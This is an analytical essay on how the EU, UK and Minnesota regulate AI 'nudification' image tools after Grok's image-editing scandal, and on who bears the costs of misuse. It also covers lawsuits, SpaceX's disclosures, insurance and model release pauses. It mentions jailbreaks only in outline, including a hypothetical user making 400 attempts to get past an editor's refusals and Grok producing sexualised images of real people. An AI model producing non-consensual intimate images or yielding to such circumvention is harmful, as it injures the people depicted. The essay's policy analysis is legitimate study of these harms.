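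Enforcement will be easiest against firms that have offices and revenue in Europe. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began, though that is too soon to judge the law. But small operators can move or rename a website cheaply, and the fines may not deter them. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover. Under the AI Act, large companies face the higher of the two and small and medium-sized firms the lower, so a site with €1 million in yearly turnover risks at most €70,000.

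### Would the Digital Services Act have been enough?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already covered X. It requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children. They must also do this before launching a feature likely to affect those risks critically. They then have to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks, and pay for an independent audit every year. A photo editor that answers public requests to alter strangers' pictures seems to need an assessment before launch.

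Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that X failed in these duties. None of the three annual reports X has published assessed Grok as a risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material "a highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports' discussion of children was mostly about age checks and minors' access to the platform. Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a system related to it. She doubts that adding new prohibitions would be better than vigorously enforcing the existing rules.

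This argument is strong in X's case. The DSA's duties were in force when the editor launched, and they aren't limited to images of exposed intimate parts, so they could have covered the bikini pictures too. An honest assessment would also have had to consider who was overseeing the product, and Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

But the DSA's systemic-risk duties could not have replaced the ban. They apply only to the largest platforms, which excludes the typical nudification site and probably many separate image generators. They also depend on a regulator reading the reports critically and acting fast enough. The Commission had not finished its investigation of Grok by early December, more than eleven months after the editor appeared. A clear prohibition may be quicker to enforce, though nobody has tested this yet, because the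 Commission only has to show that the product makes the forbidden pictures and lacks adequate safeguards, not that a risk was systemic.

When an AI system is built into a very large platform, the Commission now enforces both the AI Act and the DSA, and it is supposed to start from the platform's own risk assessment and audit. If the platform left the AI system out of its assessment, the Commission has no assessment of that system to start from. The EU's AI Office can still investigate, but Vergnolle is right that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their built-in services to assess.

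### Britain's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act also starts with a risk assessment, which a service must repeat before significantly changing its design. The service must then take proportionate measures to prevent users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, and must remove such content swiftly when it learns of it. These kinds include intimate images shared without consent, whether a camera or an AI model produced them. The act clearly covers X, and Ofcom, which enforces it, has been investigating X over Grok since January.

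Ofcom's main new measure on intimate images, which it fast-tracked in 2026, is hash matching. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded picture, and the service compares it with the codes of known abusive images without having to store those images. This can save victims from reporting the same picture repeatedly. But hash matching cannot catch the first copy of a new fake, because no database holds its code yet, so it would miss nearly all the output of an image editor that produces thousands of new pictures an hour.

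Under the act, a service that follows the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the duty those measures concern. Firms like the certainty this gives them, and a user who defeats a recommended measure does not put the firm in breach. Critics worry because the codes concentrate on finding and removing illegal content, so a firm could follow them closely while its image model refused very few requests.

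The act's main duties concern services where users can share content with each other, so they may not cover a chatbot that shows a picture only to the person who asked for it. Ministers promised early in 2026 to close this gap. The gap never affected the Grok account on X, because it posted its pictures in public replies.

### Minnesota's ban on the result

Minnesota's nudification law passed the state's House with one vote against and its Senate unanimously, and took effect on August 1, 2026. According to the Minnesota House of Representatives, it bars a service from letting users nudify pictures, nudifying pictures for them, or advertising that it can. Nudifying means creating a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photograph of an identifiable person did not show. Victims can sue for up to three times their actual damages. The attorney general can also seek up to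 $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use", according to the text from the Minnesota Legislature.

xAI sued in the last week of July. Its complaint, as Fortune (2026) describes it, objects that the law has no safe harbor for a company that tries in good faith to prevent such pictures. It also says the law applies to pictures whose subject consented or even made the picture, and that its definition of intimate parts includes some that people routinely display in public.

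The law has one exception, for tools that depend on the user's own technical skill. It presumably protects ordinary photo-editing software, where the user does the work. A firm might argue that it also covers jailbreaks, because its system would not have made the picture without an unusually skilful user. An earlier draft, the Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 1606* (2025), defined the skill as a human creator's judgment in "directing, shaping, or controlling the output". That describes a retoucher much better than someone who gets around a model's refusal. The Minnesota House Research Department (2026) summarises the enacted exception more vaguely, as including artistic skill or "substantial application of the technology". No court has yet ruled on whether circumvention could qualify.

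xAI is not alone in objecting to Minnesota's law on free-speech grounds. American courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content, which requires the state to have a compelling reason and to restrict no more speech than necessary. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), argues that the law restricts more than necessary because it isn't limited to pictures made without consent, and could cover someone who edits a photograph of herself. He points out that the state's Supreme Court had already shown legislators how to write such a law. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), that court upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images, partly because it applied only when the person sharing them knew, or should have known, that the subject had not consented. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an early version of the nudification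 law but opposed the final one, saying that it failed to balance free speech against the harm to victims.

Minnesota's reply is partly procedural. xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so it has to show that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says in its court filing that xAI has not come close to showing this and effectively concedes that the law has many constitutional uses. This is a good answer for now, since most people who use such a tool on someone else's photograph have surely not asked permission. It would be weaker in a later case brought by an artist whose subject had consented.

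Minnesota could have written a consent exception that demands proof, as the EU did. That weakens a better defence of leaving it out, which is that an exception that users could claim by ticking a box would protect nobody. Minnesota also orders every firm to refuse all revealing edits, with a very large penalty, though refusing them would be a sensible default for a firm to choose for itself. The EU's lawmakers defended their ban against the same kind of objection by pointing out that it exempts consensual pictures and asks only for reasonable measures from systems not meant for nudification, and Minnesota's law has neither limit.

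The courts have so far ruled only on whether Minnesota can enforce the law while xAI's challenge continues. Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it on July 31 and again on September 4, when he found that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State", according to CBS News. In the latest ruling, on October 2, a federal appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, put the law on hold during the challenge, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Courts normally consider a party's chance of winning before they grant such an order, so it suggests that the judges took xAI's case seriously, but it doesn't decide whether the law is constitutional.

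The law still changed the product. xAI had told the court that it would have "no practical choice but to restrict" Grok's image editing, and *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company had altered Grok in the state before the September ruling. Supporters can argue that the threat of a large fine achieved in weeks what months of criticism had not, while xAI can argue that lawful editing suffered. Which of them is right depends on what Grok stopped doing, which a comparison of the same requests inside and outside Minnesota would have shown.

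### One persistent user under three standards

Suppose an image editor refuses requests for revealing edits of uploaded photographs and also checks each finished picture. Paid testers have rarely got past these safeguards, even when they adapted their methods. Over a weekend, a man makes 400 attempts from several accounts and finally gets a realistic nude picture of a colleague. The firm notices on Monday, bans him and blocks the method.

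Under a ban on the result, like Minnesota's, the firm is probably in breach. It could argue that it didn't "allow" something it had worked hard to stop, but the statute has no good-faith exception. The maximum penalty for the one picture is $500,000. Good filters still reduce the total penalty by reducing the number of violations. If people in the state made 10,000 hostile attempts and one in 400 succeeded, the firm would face at most $12.5 million. If it had no filters and every attempt succeeded, the maximum would be $5 billion. Even the best available filters leave the firm facing large penalties, which it can avoid only by withdrawing the editor or refusing many more harmless requests.

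The firm very likely complies with a duty to take reasonable measures, like the EU ban's second route. Its safeguards match the best in the industry, it corrected the misuse promptly, and a single success in 400 tries may not be reproducible. That changes if the man posts his method online, hundreds of people repeat it, and the firm does nothing for a month, because the firm has then failed to correct a known weakness with a reproducible outcome.

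X seems to have treated the DSA as a duty to assess and document risk. Under such a duty, the man's picture would hardly matter, because one picture isn't a systemic risk. A firm that had recorded the danger and explained its filters would have met this standard, but even a firm with excellent filters could be in trouble if it had never written the assessment.

If the editor has weak filters but a well-written risk report, the result ban punishes the firm for every picture, but only after someone has made one. The duty to take reasonable measures can apply earlier, since a regulator can test the product before anyone is hurt. The documentation duty is the only one the firm could meet on paper, and X's "low risk" rating shows how easily this can happen. But the DSA also requires the steps a firm takes to be effective, so a regulator who looked beyond the paperwork and tested the filters could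 find a breach.

As a fairly simple remedy, risk reports should have to include test results, such as how often adaptive testers got forbidden pictures, how long it took them, and how quickly the firm fixed the flaws they found. A firm could still choose friendly testers, but a regulator could repeat the tests and compare the results.

For fines, the duty to take reasonable measures seems the best of the three. It spares careful firms, allows careless ones to be fined before there is a victim, and gives both a reason to keep up as safeguards improve. Its weakness is that a firm can't be sure in advance what a regulator will find reasonable. It also provides no compensation for the colleague shown in the picture. But fines and compensation serve different purposes, so a legislature could combine this duty with strict liability towards victims. Minnesota's law provides for both a fine and compensation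 for the same act.

The DEFIANCE Act, the main proposal in Congress on users' misuse of AI for sexual deepfakes, takes another approach. The version the Senate passed in January 2026 would let people shown in such pictures sue anyone who knowingly makes or shares them. The colleague could use it to sue the man who spent his weekend on her photograph, if she can find out who he is, but it would set no standard for the image editor he used.

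## What does misuse cost a firm, and who pays?

A firm starts paying for misuse long before a court fines it. Staff investigate, engineers block the method, and lawyers respond to the people shown in the generated images. Firms publish few of these costs. The largest sum that commentators have linked to Grok is probably mostly unrelated to Grok.

| Cost | Published figure | What the public can't see |
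|---|---|---|
| Investigation and moderation | $55,000 in prizes for Anthropic's 2025 jailbreak contest; under 1% extra computing for its newest filter design | Staff and case reviews |
| Legal defence | None for the Grok cases | Fees for lawyers and expert witnesses |
| Settlements and penalties | None yet in the states' Grok cases | What the companies would pay to settle |
| Lost features or markets | 19 days without Claude Fable 5 | Lost sales |
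| Delayed releases | None in money | Sales that go to competitors |
| Reputation | None | Customers who leave or never come |

The two figures in the first row leave out staff, the most expensive part of moderation. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a team of specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. If a service refused 5,000 requests a day and a person spent five minutes checking each one, the checks would take about 417 hours a day, or 52 people working eight-hour shifts. At $50 an hour, that would cost $7.6 million a year, so firms have a strong reason to let software make most of these decisions.

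Temporarily withdrawing a product can cost far more. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that Anthropic withdrew both models over what it called a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". To illustrate with invented numbers, if a model earned $10 million a day and customers moved 60% of that spending to the firm's other models, 19 days offline would cost $76 million in sales. That total excludes later sales lost when customers switch to a competitor and stay there.

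Damage to a firm's reputation is the hardest loss to measure. SpaceX acknowledges periods of falling Grok downloads, but attributes them to competitors' new models, product updates and changing habits. The image scandal may have caused some of the fall, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many downloads Grok would have had if the scandal hadn't happened. Notoriety can also attract users, at least for a while.

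### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

On May 20, 2026, SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) includes about 38 pages of risk warnings, one of which concerns Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode. The gaming press covered this warning in articles such as PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*.

The company repeated it on June 1 in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It tells investors that these modes carry "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery, lawsuits, advertiser backlash, and limits on selling its products in some countries or through some partners. Apple or Google could also remove its apps from their stores, and new laws might force it to restrict or drop the permissive modes.

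These warnings don't show how likely the events are. American investors can sue over a registration statement that omits an important fact, while an extra warning takes only a few lines of text. Lawyers therefore warn about almost everything, and SpaceX's list also covers satellite collisions and the possible failure of a lunar economy. If companies warn about 95% of the risks that later materialise and 90% of those that don't, a reader who gave a risk a 10% chance should raise that to only 10.5% on seeing the warning. SpaceX also cautions that its references to past events are examples and do not indicate what is likely to happen again.

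Admissions about the past are more useful. SpaceX writes that regulators' actions could include loss of access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past". It also confirms that it faces investigations and lawsuits over sexualised images of women and children. Companies have a legal reason to be candid about such problems. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court held that a warning can mislead investors if it presents a problem as hypothetical when it has already happened.

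Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026, and an investor comparing it with SpaceX should give equally little weight to general warnings from either company. Their records differ more. SpaceX's best-documented trouble with misuse is a series of lawsuits and inquiries over Grok's images of people, while Anthropic's is the suspension of Fable 5, which interrupted its own business. Excellent image filters might help SpaceX and a good relationship with export officials might help Anthropic, but neither would do much for the other company.

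### What does the $530 million cover?

SpaceX reported a $530 million reserve for lawsuits, but its filing doesn't support attributing the whole reserve to Grok's explicit images. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, presents it that way.

Under American accounting rules, a company records a reserve when a loss is probable and it can reasonably estimate the amount. SpaceX's $530 million is its total for all such losses on December 31, 2025. The company does not divide it by case. Its list of significant legal matters includes:

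- a €120 million fine from the European Commission, over X's blue checkmarks, its advertising records and researchers' access to data
- a patent case over video sharing, in which a jury awarded $105 million and the judge added $67 million in interest
- a copyright suit by music publishers
- two Dutch privacy cases and another patent suit
- the lawsuits over Grok's images.

The fine and the patent award together come to roughly $310 million, nearly three-fifths of the reserve. SpaceX is challenging both and hasn't disclosed how much it set aside for either. But their size shows that the company could have set aside a reserve this large without Grok.

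The dates also make it likely that little or none of the $530 million was for Grok. Grok's photo editor appeared on X two days before the end of the year, and the first Grok lawsuit that SpaceX names came on January 23. Some of the money could still be for Grok, because accountants can use later information about something that had already happened by the end of the year. However, a new lawsuit seldom allows a reasonable estimate of the loss. SpaceX says it will defend the Grok cases vigorously, and that it can't estimate possible losses in matters outside the reserve.

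The reserve then fell by $176 million, to the $354 million reported in the company's first quarterly report on August 4 (MLex, *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*, 2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) describes the legal matters in that report as a mixture of privacy, sexualised deepfakes and intellectual property. A reserve can fall because a company pays a claim, settles for less than it expected or wins. Without knowing which of these happened, we can't tell whether the drop is good or bad news about Grok.

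A company can also lose more than it reserves. In one of the Dutch cases, a foundation seeks between €250 and €2,500 each for 11 million people, or €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion. That claim alone is many times the reserve, though the court has refused to let the case proceed as a class action. The reserve may also leave out lawyers' fees, since companies can record them as they arise.

Even if the whole reserve had been for Grok, it would have been small compared with SpaceX's losses on AI. The company's AI business, which includes X, had an operating loss of about $6.4 billion in 2025, twelve times the reserve. Managers willing to lose that much to build an AI business may not change a popular feature to avoid an ordinary-sized lawsuit.

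### One violation or three million?

The states' cases could cost much more than an ordinary lawsuit, depending on what a court counts as one violation. Under their consumer protection laws, Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and Virginia up to $2,500.

| Number of violations | Oregon's maximum | Virginia's maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1, such as a single misleading statement | $25,000 | $2,500 |
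| 1,000 | $25 million | $2.5 million |
| 23,000, the estimated number of sexualised images that appeared to show children | $575 million | $57.5 million |
| 100,000 | $2.5 billion | $250 million |
| 3 million, the estimated number of sexualised images | $75 billion | $7.5 billion |

The largest sums are unrealistic because both image estimates are worldwide, and each state would have to connect the violations to its own law and consumers. If one in a thousand of the 3 million images qualified, Oregon's maximum would be $75 million and Virginia's $7.5 million. The states must also prove wilfulness, and judges can set a penalty far below the maximum.

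What a court counts as one violation can still determine the size of a penalty. California sued Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. The trial judge counted 275,195 violations, largely by estimating how many marketing communications the company had made, and charged $1,250 for each, for a total of almost $344 million. In 2022 an appeals court removed the penalties for spoken communications because the state had not shown what the sales staff said. The court kept the rate of $1,250 per violation, and the total fell to about $302 million.

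In the Grok cases, a court could count violations by the number of misleading statements, consumers who saw them, days on which the companies left a defect undisclosed, or images. Counting statements or consumers best fits a deception claim, because the offence is misleading people. Counting images better fits Oregon's argument that offering the product with such weak protections was itself unlawful. The companies have good reason to argue for counting statements, and the states for whichever measure gives the largest number they can prove.

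### Passing the bill to users

Online services often include an indemnity in their terms, a promise by the user to reimburse the firm for losses the user causes. A victim can still sue the firm. The firm then has a claim against the user, but that claim is rarely worth much.

To recover money from a user, the firm has to identify them, and they may have given a false name or live abroad. It then has to show that the user agreed to the terms, which xAI has already had trouble doing in California. Courts tend to be suspicious of a contract that makes a consumer pay for a company's own carelessness. The user also needs to have money. Suppose a firm pays a victim $1 million and has a 20% chance of finding the user and winning. If the user owns $30,000, the claim is worth $6,000 on average, which wouldn't cover the legal fees.

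Home insurance is unlikely to help, because it normally excludes harm the policyholder caused on purpose. The indemnity is therefore close to worthless as a source of money from individuals, though it is worth more against a business customer with assets and a signed contract. It may still deter a few people who read it, and it supports the firm's public argument that users are to blame.

### Contracts between developers and deployers

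When the developer and the deployer are different firms, their contract determines who ultimately pays. A developer usually requires the deployer to follow its usage rules and may limit its own liability to what the deployer paid it over the past year. Under that limit, a deployer that pays $200,000 a year and loses a $5 million lawsuit would recover at most $200,000 from the developer, even if the model's weak refusals were the main cause of the loss.

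Developers can also indemnify their customers. SpaceX tells investors that it gives indemnities to customers and suppliers, that these may have no maximum, and that past payments have been immaterial. It had set aside nothing for them at the end of 2025. Its examples of what they cover are broken agreements, its services and intellectual property claims. Such an indemnity may not cover a deployer whose user makes a fake nude picture.

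A contract can encourage good safeguards by making legal protection conditional on their use. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over its AI products' output if they use the products' built-in filters. A developer could make a similar promise for claims over abusive images. The deployer would keep the filters on to stay protected, and the developer would have a financial reason to make sure they worked.

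Contracts between Grok's developer and X offer little protection against the costs of misuse, because the two companies have belonged to the same group since March 2025. Any payment between them would leave the group no better off.

### Will an insurer pay?

Many businesses carry general liability insurance, which typically covers physical injury, property damage and some harms from publishing, including invasions of privacy. A fake intimate picture might count as a publishing harm. But since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by Verisk, a company that drafts policy wording for the industry. One version removes all three kinds of cover where generative AI caused the harm. A narrower one removes only the cover for publishing harms, which matters most for an image editor.

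The exclusions are optional, so a deployer has to check whether its own policy includes them. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website may discover only after it is sued that its insurer no longer covers what the chatbot does. Insurance also tends not to cover deliberate wrongdoing by the policyholder, and many states restrict insurance for fines or punitive damages.

Specialist policies fill part of the gap. In 2025 Armilla began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. This suits a chatbot whose accuracy drops after an update, but may not cover a jailbreak that has worked since launch, because the model's performance never got worse. Buyers worried about misuse need a policy that explicitly covers it.

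Large developers have trouble buying enough insurance at any price. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the amount much lower. Even the higher figure is less than an eighth of the $2.5 billion that 100,000 violations could cost in Oregon. SpaceX says it carries less insurance than many other companies, and in some cases none.

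A firm's shareholders bear whatever losses its users, business partners and insurers don't. Outside shareholders at SpaceX and Anthropic can do little about the decisions that create the risk. Musk controls SpaceX through shares with ten votes each, and Anthropic's public shareholders will have almost no control, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's filing. Musk does bear much of the loss himself, because he is a very large shareholder.

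Some of the losses from misuse fall on people outside the firm. A woman who spends weeks reporting fake pictures of herself loses that time and may get nothing back. Honest customers lose out too. IT Brief New Zealand reports that many of the actions Fable 5 blocks are part of routine professional security testing, and that Anthropic is restricting them until it can better limit access to trusted users. A security tester who has to do that work by hand loses time, and that loss doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

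### Paying before anyone is hurt

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He also said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but to improve security and alignment. Only the pause in releases is a cost of preventing misuse, and Anthropic bears it before anyone has misused the models it is holding back.

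The cost of a pause depends on whether it delays sales or loses them. For example, a new model might bring in an extra $200 million a month for six months, until a better one replaces it. If a two-month pause moves all six months back, the firm still earns the full $1.2 billion, but two months late, so it loses little. If a competitor's model makes the new model obsolete on the original date anyway, the firm loses $400 million, a third of the total. The second case seems more realistic, since leading companies release models every few weeks.

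Customers are also worse off, because they have to use an older model in the meantime. But the firm avoids the expense of withdrawing a model that people already depend on. Anthropic went through such a withdrawal when Fable 5 was suspended.

A pause gives engineers an unusually direct incentive to improve the filters, because the firm can sell the model sooner if they do. But Anthropic decides when the filters are good enough, and commercial pressure to end the pause will grow each week. The pause would be more convincing if the company published what test results would end it and let outsiders run the tests.

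### Better safeguards or safer wording?

A firm can reduce what misuse costs it by improving the product or by revising the text around it. Revising the text is much cheaper. A lawyer can add a risk factor, lengthen the terms of service and delete a boast about safety in a few days, while a good filter takes specialists, computing and some lost business. A sensible firm will therefore revise the text however good its filters are. The important question is whether it will still have a reason to pay for a good filter.

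This depends largely on what a court counts when it sets the penalty. Suppose an editor produces 10,000 unlawful images a year and a $5 million filter would prevent 90% of them. If a court would impose $2,500 for each image, the filter cuts the penalty from $25 million to $2.5 million and easily pays for itself. If the court would instead count ten misleading statements at the same rate, the penalty is $25,000 with or without the filter, and the firm can avoid it by deleting the statements. A deception law that counts statements therefore rewards careful wording, though Oregon's claim about undisclosed defects means that saying nothing also carries some risk.

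Insurance has a similar weakness. If an insurer charges every firm the same premium because it can't tell good filters from bad ones, a careless firm can cover its losses without improving its filters. An insurer that tests the product with adaptive attackers, and charges more when they succeed, gives the firm a reason to improve. The generative-AI exclusions also give deployers a reason to improve, because they leave deployers to bear the loss, but only if deployers notice the exclusion and could pay a large claim.

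Promises are less likely to spare a firm from losing access to a market, because a government or app store that blocks a product can ask for a demonstration before letting it back in. This works best when they test for the right thing. The order against Fable 5 changed the product very quickly, but it probably didn't make anyone much safer if, as Anthropic says, weaker models could already do the same thing.
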